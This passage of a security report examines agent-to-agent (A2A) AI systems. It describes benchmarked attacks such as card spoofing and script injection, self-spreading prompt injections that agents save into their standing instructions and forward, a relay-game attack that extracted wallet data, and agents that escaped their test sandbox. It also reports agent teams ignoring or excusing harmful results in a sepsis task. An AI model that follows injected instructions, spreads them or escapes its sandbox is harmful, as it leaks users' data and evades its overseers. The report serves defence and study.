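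The researchers reported the context and identity weaknesses to the A2A project. According to their paper, the project's steering committee has responded and is working with them on the specification, but the paper doesn't include the committee's response.

### Attacks on a working travel system

In *A2ASECBENCH*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) attacked a running system based on the A2A project's sample code, in which a host agent passes a user's requests to three remote agents. They adapted the code to travel, healthcare and finance. The table shows the travel results, and its last column shows the results with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails added as a filter between the user and the system.

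| Attack | How it could affect flight bookings | Success | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | The assistant picks a look-alike of the booking agent's card | 82% | not tested |
| Capability cloaking | The booking agent has harmful functions that its card leaves out | 100% | not tested |
| Half-open task flooding | An attacker starts many bookings and never supplies the missing details | 100% | 91% |
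| Cycle overflow | The agents keep passing a booking round in a circle | 100% | 66% |
| Agent-side request forgery | A link makes an agent fetch a secret from its own internal network | 100% | 37% |
| Script injection | The itinerary contains code meant to run in Ana's browser | 100% | 94% |

The perfect scores reflect the sample code more than A2A services in general. Capability cloaking counted as successful if the system failed to notice the hidden function, and the sample code did not check for one. Script injection counted as successful once a document containing the test code reached the client, whether or not a browser would have run it.

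In the card spoofing test, the agent had to find one genuine card among 11 and failed 82% of the time, only slightly better than the 91% expected from picking at random. The 82% is an average over several models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may do better, but no model can reliably recognise a good copy from the text of the card alone.

Several of these attacks have familiar remedies. A service can limit how many unfinished tasks each client may have, stop a task that keeps returning to the same agents, and refuse links to internal addresses. The filter was a poor substitute for these limits because it wasn't designed to track a task's state.

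### Why a valid login is not enough

When the booking agent logs in, the airline's agent learns that the travel company is calling. The login doesn't show whether Ana authorised a purchase, how much she was willing to spend, or whether her assistant was allowed to pass the task on. The login is just as valid if the booking agent orders a $900 ticket, or if a prompt injection misled the assistant before it sent the request.

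The airline can't easily restrict the booking agent to certain actions either. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project that builds identity systems for agents, points out that an A2A message has no field for the skill or action the client wants, so the receiving agent has to work it out from the text. The airline therefore can't enforce a rule such as "this client may search but not buy" by checking a field when the message arrives. Such rules are easier to enforce in MCP because each call includes the name of a tool.

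*What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes how Eon, a cloud data company, ran into this gap. Eon's agents give different answers depending on who asks, because teams define terms such as "active customer" differently. A2A had no proper place for the identity of the person asking, so Eon wrote it into the context ID. This works because Eon controls both agents, but it would be unsafe between companies that don't trust each other, since a caller could enter someone else's identity. Schifter would still choose A2A, mainly because customers can add their own agents without Eon changing its software.

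An attacker could also exploit the approval in step 6. Ana sees a payment request that seems to come from her assistant, and she cannot verify through the protocol which agent started it. A malicious booking agent could ask for a permission the airline never needed. If Ana's payment credential passes back through the booking agent, that agent could also keep a copy and use it later.

The specification recommends sending such credentials directly to the agent that needs them or, if they must pass through a chain of agents, binding them to that agent so that nobody else can use them. Both measures would help a great deal, but Lotfi and colleagues object that the protocol never identifies the agent at the far end, so Ana's side can't know which agent to bind the credential to.

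A2A also does not define what an approval covers. The current working draft of the specification, as quoted by AGNTCY, leaves the scope, duration and withdrawal of an approval to the agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an add-on to the protocol.

### Signed cards and certified skills

A2A allows a company to sign its Agent Card but doesn't require it. A signature lets clients detect changes to the card and reject look-alikes that the company didn't sign. This would stop many spoofing attacks, provided that the client requires a signature and already has the company's public key. If the client instead accepts a key from an address in the card, an attacker can sign a false card and supply the matching key.

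AGNTCY offers a signed "badge" that connects an agent card to its publisher. The badge works between companies that have no previous relationship, but the client still has to decide whether to trust the publisher.

A signature doesn't prove that an agent has the skills it lists. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that independent organisations certify these skills. For example, a travel association could certify a booking agent. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) proposes using verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a client can check without contacting the issuer. The A2A Project's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* would let agents present these credentials during a task, but it is still experimental. Certification also provides little evidence of how an agent will handle Ana's passport number in the future.

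### Short-lived and narrowed access tokens

An access token can be limited to one receiver, a few actions and a few minutes. The issuer can also bind it to a secret key held by the agent. The agent then has to prove with each request that it has the key, so someone who copies only the token can't use it.

For Ana's booking, a suitable token would allow the purchase of one ticket for up to $400. If the booking agent tried to spend $900, the airline's payment system could refuse, regardless of the message's contents. But the companies would need a shared format for the limit so that the payment system could read it. AGNTCY has drafted what such a token could contain but doesn't issue one yet. Its current system checks rules at every call, and these rules can allow or block named tools or require a person's approval. The rules apply to the agent rather than to a single task.

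AGNTCY supports its case with an OpenAI evaluation in which agents working on a security test escaped their isolated environment and reached Hugging Face's live systems. The example only partly fits, because the agents escaped through an unknown software flaw that no access token would have fixed. Narrow tokens could still limit what such an agent can do afterwards with the access it was given.

Short-lived tokens are awkward for slow tasks. If Ana approves the payment the next morning, a ten-minute token will have expired and the agents will need a new one. A narrow token also doesn't prevent bad choices within its limits. The booking agent could still buy a $399 ticket with two stops when a direct flight costs $250.

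### Chains of delegation that others can verify

A chain of delegation records who gave authority to whom. The airline's agent might receive a token like the one below, simplified from AGNTCY's proposal:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "anas-assistant" }
  },
  "audience": "airline-agent",
  "taskId": "flight-17",
  "action": "buy-ticket",
  "maxPriceUSD": 400,
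  "expires": "2026-12-05T15:10:00Z"
}
```

The outer `sub` names the person whose authority the agents are using. The `act` entry names the agent now acting for her, and the `act` entry nested inside it names the agent that acted before that one. A login service that the airline trusts signs the token, so the booking agent can't change the price or add Ana's name to a request of its own.

Each agent may pass on only authority it already has. If $P_k$ is the set of actions open to the agent at position $k$ in the chain, then

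$$P_{k+1}\subseteq P_k$$

The booking agent could lower the limit to $380 when it passes the task on, but couldn't raise it. Ana could also forbid any further delegation. Giving the booking agent limited permission like this is better than giving it Ana's own login, which would let it do everything she can do and would hide its part in the purchase.

The method fails if one participant ignores the rules or removes the chain from the request, unless the next agent refuses requests without a chain. The method may also reveal more about Ana's other services than the airline needs to know. Existing standards only partly support it. RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for exchanging tokens, allows a list of earlier agents but prohibits receivers from basing access decisions on them. An airline would need additional rules to reject requests that passed through an unknown agent.

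Even a perfect chain of signatures shows only that Ana authorized her assistant to buy a ticket. The signatures would still be valid if the assistant had misunderstood the destination.

### Running an agent in isolated hardware

Secure hardware of the kind Google uses for federated training could also protect Ana's data from the travel company's own staff. The hardware uses a procedure called attestation to prove to the assistant which program is running.

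1. The assistant sends the booking agent's machine a random number.
2. The processor computes a hash of the loaded program. It signs the hash, the random number and a new public key whose private half exists only inside that program.
3. The assistant checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of a version someone has examined. The random number shows that the answer is fresh.
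4. The assistant encrypts Ana's passport number with the public key, so that only the program can read it.

This is the only one of the four remedies that gives evidence about the software on the other side. But the hash doesn't show how a language model inside the program will respond to an unusual message, and a prompt injection works just as well in isolated hardware. If the program sends the text to a model hosted elsewhere, the proof doesn't cover that model. The protection also ends when the booking agent sends the passport number to the airline, unless the airline's agent runs in isolated hardware too.

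Someone has to examine the program, and do so again after every update. This is hard to reconcile with A2A's goal of letting companies keep their agents' workings private, although an independent auditor could examine the program in confidence. Attestation also doesn't show what Ana authorised, so it would have to be combined with a token or a chain of delegation.

### IETF and 3GPP in late 2026

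The IETF has finished standards for exchanging tokens, restricting them to one receiver and binding them to a key. It lacks an agreed way to combine these standards for chains of agents. Most of the work on this is in Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless someone renews them.

Two drafts in the IETF's OAuth working group have the most support. Client ID Metadata Documents would let an agent log in at a partner company without registering there first, because the partner can fetch the agent's public keys from a web address the agent's owner controls. MCP already recommends this method. Transaction Tokens would carry information about earlier calls, but only within one organisation's systems or a similar trusted area. Both were still drafts in August, according to AGNTCY.

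Other proposals are at an earlier stage. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a July draft on how agents log in and receive permissions, has not expired. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a new system for agents' access and identity. It had reached its tenth numbered revision by August and expires on 7 February 2027, but it lists no working group. *Agent Security Evaluation Benchmark* (Han, 2026) proposes tests, including some for agents that misuse another party's authority, and expires on 6 January 2027. The February version of IETF's *CAAM* (2026), which combined identity, permissions and attestation in a single decision, has expired.

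3GPP's work is further from a solution. Its SA4 group has measured how much traffic A2A exchanges produce, which helps network operators plan capacity but doesn't show who may act for whom. 3GPP is still studying 6G and plans to write the first specifications in Release 21, so any binding rules for agents on 6G networks would come later. A mobile network could in principle authenticate the phone that Ana's assistant runs on, but the airline would still need separate proof that she agreed to buy the ticket.

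## Private data and hostile instructions in chains of agents

Ana's assistant can tell the booking agent about her heart condition, although that agent needs only her name, dates and price limit. The booking agent's reply can also contain an instruction that her assistant follows and passes on to other agents. Both can happen even when every agent has a valid login, TLS encrypts every message and all the signatures match, because the agents themselves send the text.

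### What a label on a record changes

Mahapatra (2026), in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, tested how an agent treats a private record. In one task, the agent read an invented customer record through a local MCP tool, then either wrote a message to a remote agent through A2A or stopped. Its standing instructions prohibited sending confidential, internal or sensitive content unless the user or the task authorised it.

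Each of ten records came in three versions with the same name, email address, phone number, account ID, internal note and login credential. One version began with the label "CONFIDENTIAL - INTERNAL ONLY", one with "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE", and one had no label. Each of four models handled every version four times, for a total of 480 trials. The table shows how often the message contained at least one of the six values word for word.

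| Model | Confidential | No label | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

The label mainly affected whether Claude Sonnet 5 wrote to the remote agent, and whenever it did, it copied at least one of the values. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote to the remote agent in at least 36 of 40 trials under each label, but usually copied none of the values. Only one message in the experiment contained the login credential.

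The experiment can't show whether a "confidential" label protects anything, because the models hardly ever copied from unlabelled records either. The public label clearly mattered for Claude Sonnet 5. Following it isn't obviously a mistake, since the label could count as authorisation. But it means that whoever can edit a record may be able to release its contents by adding one line. (Mahapatra didn't test this with an attacker.)

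An earlier experiment by Mahapatra tested false approvals. The remote agent either claimed that someone had already approved a change and told the local agent to make it, or said that approval was still pending. In 319 usable trials, no model asked to use a tool that changes anything. This is weak evidence of resistance, because the task may have given the models little reason to use such a tool. A version with a genuine approval would be a useful comparison. The false approval did have some effect on Claude Sonnet 5, which stopped in 95% of trials when approval was pending but in only 25% when the remote agent claimed approval had been given. In the other trials it typically ran a harmless check.

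### Does the disclosure fit its purpose?

Many privacy benchmarks for agents use a theory called contextual integrity, because counting copied values doesn't show whether the receiver needed them. Under this theory, a disclosure is appropriate if it fits the setting and purpose for which someone gave the information. Ana gives her passport number so that an airline can issue a ticket. Sending it to the airline's agent fits that purpose, but sending it to a restaurant's agent doesn't, even over a secure connection.

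El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, turned this idea into a test with 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. Each scenario has a set $V$ of private facts and a smaller set $A$ that the task requires. A message $m$ leaks if

$$\text{sim}(v,m)>0.72 \quad\text{for some } v \text{ in } V \text{ but not in } A$$

where sim is a score for how closely the message conveys the fact $v$, even in other words. A typical scenario had 29 private facts, of which the task required three. Two experts rated every fact, and it counted as required only if both thought the task probably needed it. An agent that schedules appointments, for example, needs a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis.

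The benchmark covered 4,979 runs with five models from 2024.

| Where the researchers looked | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer of a team | 27.2% |
| Memory shared by the team | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents in the team | 68.8% |
| Any of the three places in a team | 68.9% |

Dividing the work among several agents reduced the private data in final answers, but much more leaked in messages between the agents. In one audited healthcare workflow, the patient received a harmless appointment confirmation, but one agent had sent another the patient's complete medical record.

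The paper says that checking only final answers misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs (68.9% minus 27.2%). It is about 61% of the runs that leaked.

This test is strict because a run counts as a leak if a single unnecessary fact passes between two agents of the same company, even if no outsider sees it. El Yagoubi and colleagues defend this rule by pointing out that systems often log and store internal messages, which an intruder or a hosting company could read later. Half of the scenarios also included an attack, so ordinary work might leak less.

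Newer models still leak private data. *AgentCIScope* (2026) applied the same theory to different tasks and found leaks in 32.5% of tasks with Claude Opus 5, 36.9% with GPT-6 Astra and 49.4% with Claude Sonnet 5. When the agents repeated the tasks, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose to 46.0%, 48.1% and 68.7%. All three models completed more than 93% of ordinary tasks, so skill at the work didn't prevent leaks. The software around the model also affected the results, as Claude Opus 5 leaked less in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents.

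### How a message gets its receivers to repeat it

Prompt injection can turn an agent into a sender of the same injection. A self-spreading message typically works in three steps.

1. The receiving agent treats the message as an instruction. The message often gives a reason to comply, for example that it is a standard procedure or a tradition among agents.
2. The agent saves the text in a file that its software loads at the start of every session, so the instruction survives when the conversation ends.
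3. The agent sends the text to other agents, and each of them starts at step 1.

According to *AgentWorm* (2026), the second step is so effective because the software adds the contents of certain files to the agent's standing instructions without checking who wrote them. The model then treats a stranger's text as if it came from the agent's owner. If an agent refuses, the attack can also try again with different wording.

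If each affected agent contacts $k$ new agents and succeeds with probability $p$, one agent leads on average to

$$(kp)^h$$

newly affected agents after $h$ rounds. The message spreads if $kp$ is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less.

Researchers first demonstrated such attacks in 2024. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes two of these demonstrations, both on models that are now old. Morris II hid an instruction in an email, and each email assistant that retrieved it leaked data and forwarded the instruction to the next. Prompt Infection spread a message among agents within a single system.

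### Measured spread on newer models

*Red-teaming a network of agents* (Microsoft Research, April 2026) reported attacks on an internal platform with over 100 agents, which ran on models from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. The researchers sent one agent a message describing a relay game, in which they asked it to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, pick another agent and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. It used over 100 model calls, which the agents' owners would have had to pay for.

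Another attack on the same platform used three fake accounts instead of self-copying text. The accounts contacted an agent about an invented audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. The agent checked with them as a precaution, but this helped the attacker, and the agent then disclosed whom it had been messaging and what about.

Microsoft contrasts the platform results with an earlier marketplace test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection. But the two tests used different models, so the comparison doesn't show that putting a model in a network makes it easier to attack.

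Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, measured how far a message can travel from agent to agent. They connected an affected agent to a fresh one, let them exchange messages for ten turns each, and then erased the conversation so that only the agents' files remained. They then connected the newly affected agents to fresh ones. They also had a language model rewrite the messages over many generations and kept the versions that spread best. These messages told agents to advertise a cryptocurrency, secretly alter a programming tool, delete a user's files or run an unknown installation script.

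All four kinds spread steadily on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 88% of cases, the affected agent had saved the message in the file that defines its character and standing instructions. Such an agent passed the message on in 55% of meetings. Agents that saved it elsewhere succeeded in only 17%, mostly because they didn't mention it in their next session. The overall rate is therefore about

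$$0.88\times 0.55+0.12\times 0.17\approx 0.50$$

so the message would spread through a network like this one if each affected agent met more than two fresh ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the instructions and warned the other agent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But a more capable model is not always safer, since GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The four kinds of message stopped spreading when the researchers added a short paragraph telling agents to beware of self-spreading ideas. They then evolved more than 150 new messages specifically against this warning, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and none got past the first new agent. The warning probably worked because a message had to include an open request to be passed on, which is what the warning describes. The researchers concede that someone might combine such a message with a jailbreak, a prompt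 that makes a model ignore its rules.

The conditions favoured the attacker because the agents could edit their own standing instructions, had few other tasks, and talked at length with strangers. Agents with coding tasks often got distracted and did not pass the message on.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook is a public social network for AI agents that became widely known in early 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. Many people feared that a hostile instruction would spread through such a network on its own.

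Less dramatic problems did occur. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified two apparent spam campaigns on 31 January, totalling 7,179 posts. It also found a post that urged agents to download a file of instructions from an outside server into a folder where it would stay active. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counted 5,105 attempts to manipulate other agents and 572 strings that looked like access keys. *Form Without Function* (2026) found what appeared to be cloud keys and passwords in posts. These counts come from automatic searches, so some of the matches may be harmless. The references in *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) cite a Reuters report from 2 February that the security company Wiz had found a big security hole in the site itself.

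There is no good evidence that an instruction spread from agent to agent over several steps. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts up to 18 March and found about 2,000, from some 400 accounts, that were written to get agents to spread them. The most prominent attempt used instructions to post in a certain forum, save the request in memory and repeat it in future posts. Seven accounts produced most of the traffic. They posted at such regular intervals that one person probably controlled them all. A few other agents followed the instructions, but activity died down soon after the seven accounts stopped posting.

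A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer. Its installation command overwrote an agent's standing instructions, but fewer than ten posts from other agents repeated the command. Some of the religion's popularity may have come from human owners who found it funny.

The search could have missed subtle messages, because it began with a list of suspicious phrases. It also couldn't detect agents that ran a harmful command without posting about it. But its main result agrees with an experiment on a local copy of Moltbook, where researchers couldn't get any purely written message to reach a second new agent. Other posts diluted the message, and the agents were more suspicious of a public feed than of a direct message.

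### Why agents in a team check less

Agents in a team can let a problem pass even when nobody is attacking the team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same Claude model. In one task, both had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

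Nobody could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least

$$\frac{27\times 4{,}000+73\times 500}{100}=1{,}445$$

dollars per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

The team had a manager, who divided the work, and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a single agent, or a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will do on other tasks.

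The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a shared problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and discovered fewer harmful results. When they found one, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, excuse it or refer it to another agent. The table shows each arrangement's average improvement over the ordinary team in the sepsis task, across the models, and how much of that improvement disappears after accounting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

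| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Share explained by checking and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points, possibly chance | 74% |
| One agent in charge of safety | 26 points | 76% |
| Written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead could change any file, including other agents' work. The specification seems to have helped by making each programmer more cautious. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. Using both the lead and the specification was also most reliable for news recommendations, although checking and fixing explained less of the gap there.

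These percentages may overstate the role of diffusion. Another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether agents had checked and fixed problems, and it already had access to each run's outcome, though it was required to quote evidence. The study tested only Claude models and did not test attacks or privacy leaks. An agent might plausibly also ignore a medical record in another agent's message because protecting privacy isn't its assigned task, but that needs a separate test.

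### Limiting, filtering or tracking data

The most direct protection is to give each agent only the data it needs. In a typical AgentLeak scenario, an agent that receives only the three required facts can't leak the other 26, whether it makes a mistake or follows a hostile instruction. Something has to decide which data each agent needs, and *PrivacyFlow* (2026) proposes a planner that does this before the agents act. The planner itself may need to see all the data, and if it is too strict, agents will have to stop and ask for more. Limiting data reduces how much can be stolen through a hostile instruction, but it doesn't stop the instruction from spreading to other agents.

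A filter between agents can catch data that should not have been in a message, but simple filters miss most leaks. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, searching for planted markers and known formats such as card numbers found only 18% of leaks. Adding a language model that judged meaning raised this to 93%, with false alarms on 4.8% of harmless pieces of text. If a task produced 20 such pieces and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

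$$1-(1-0.048)^{20}\approx 63\%$$

The filter must also know the purpose of the task, since a diagnosis belongs in a message to a doctor. Because the filter has to read every message, it is another place where private data could leak.

Filters for hostile instructions also miss false claims that contain no instructions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out that a false claim can spread through agents that are working correctly, just as lawyers may repeat an invented citation in good faith. Isolating compromised agents doesn't help in this case, because none of the agents is compromised.

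Tracking the origin of data could help with both problems. The software, not the model, records where each piece of text came from and who may receive it. Mahapatra mentions one such system, CaMeL, which checks this record before every tool call. If an agent writes a text $y$ after reading $x_1,\dots,x_n$, a safe rule is

$$\text{recipients}(y)=\text{recipients}(x_1)\cap\dots\cap\text{recipients}(x_n)$$

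so the text may go only to those who could have received everything the agent read. Unlike the labels in Mahapatra's experiment, this rule doesn't depend on how a model interprets a line of text. But it is often too strict. If Ana's assistant has read both her flight dates and her medical notes, it can't send even the dates to the booking agent. Between companies, the rule also needs a shared format and a receiver that respects it.

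The software could keep any incoming text that originated with a stranger from changing an agent's standing instructions. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment, messages saved outside those instructions spread in only 17% of meetings, so each affected agent would have to meet about six others for the message to keep spreading. Tracking where text came from would also reveal when ten agents are repeating one source. It wouldn't have exposed the invented audit on Microsoft's platform, because those messages came from three separate accounts.

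No test seems to compare these three defences on the same tasks. Limiting data looks like the best first step against leaks, because it doesn't rely on a detector or the model's judgement. It also makes tracking less restrictive. If a separate agent handles Ana's flight and never reads her medical notes, the tracking rule allows it to send her dates to the booking agent.
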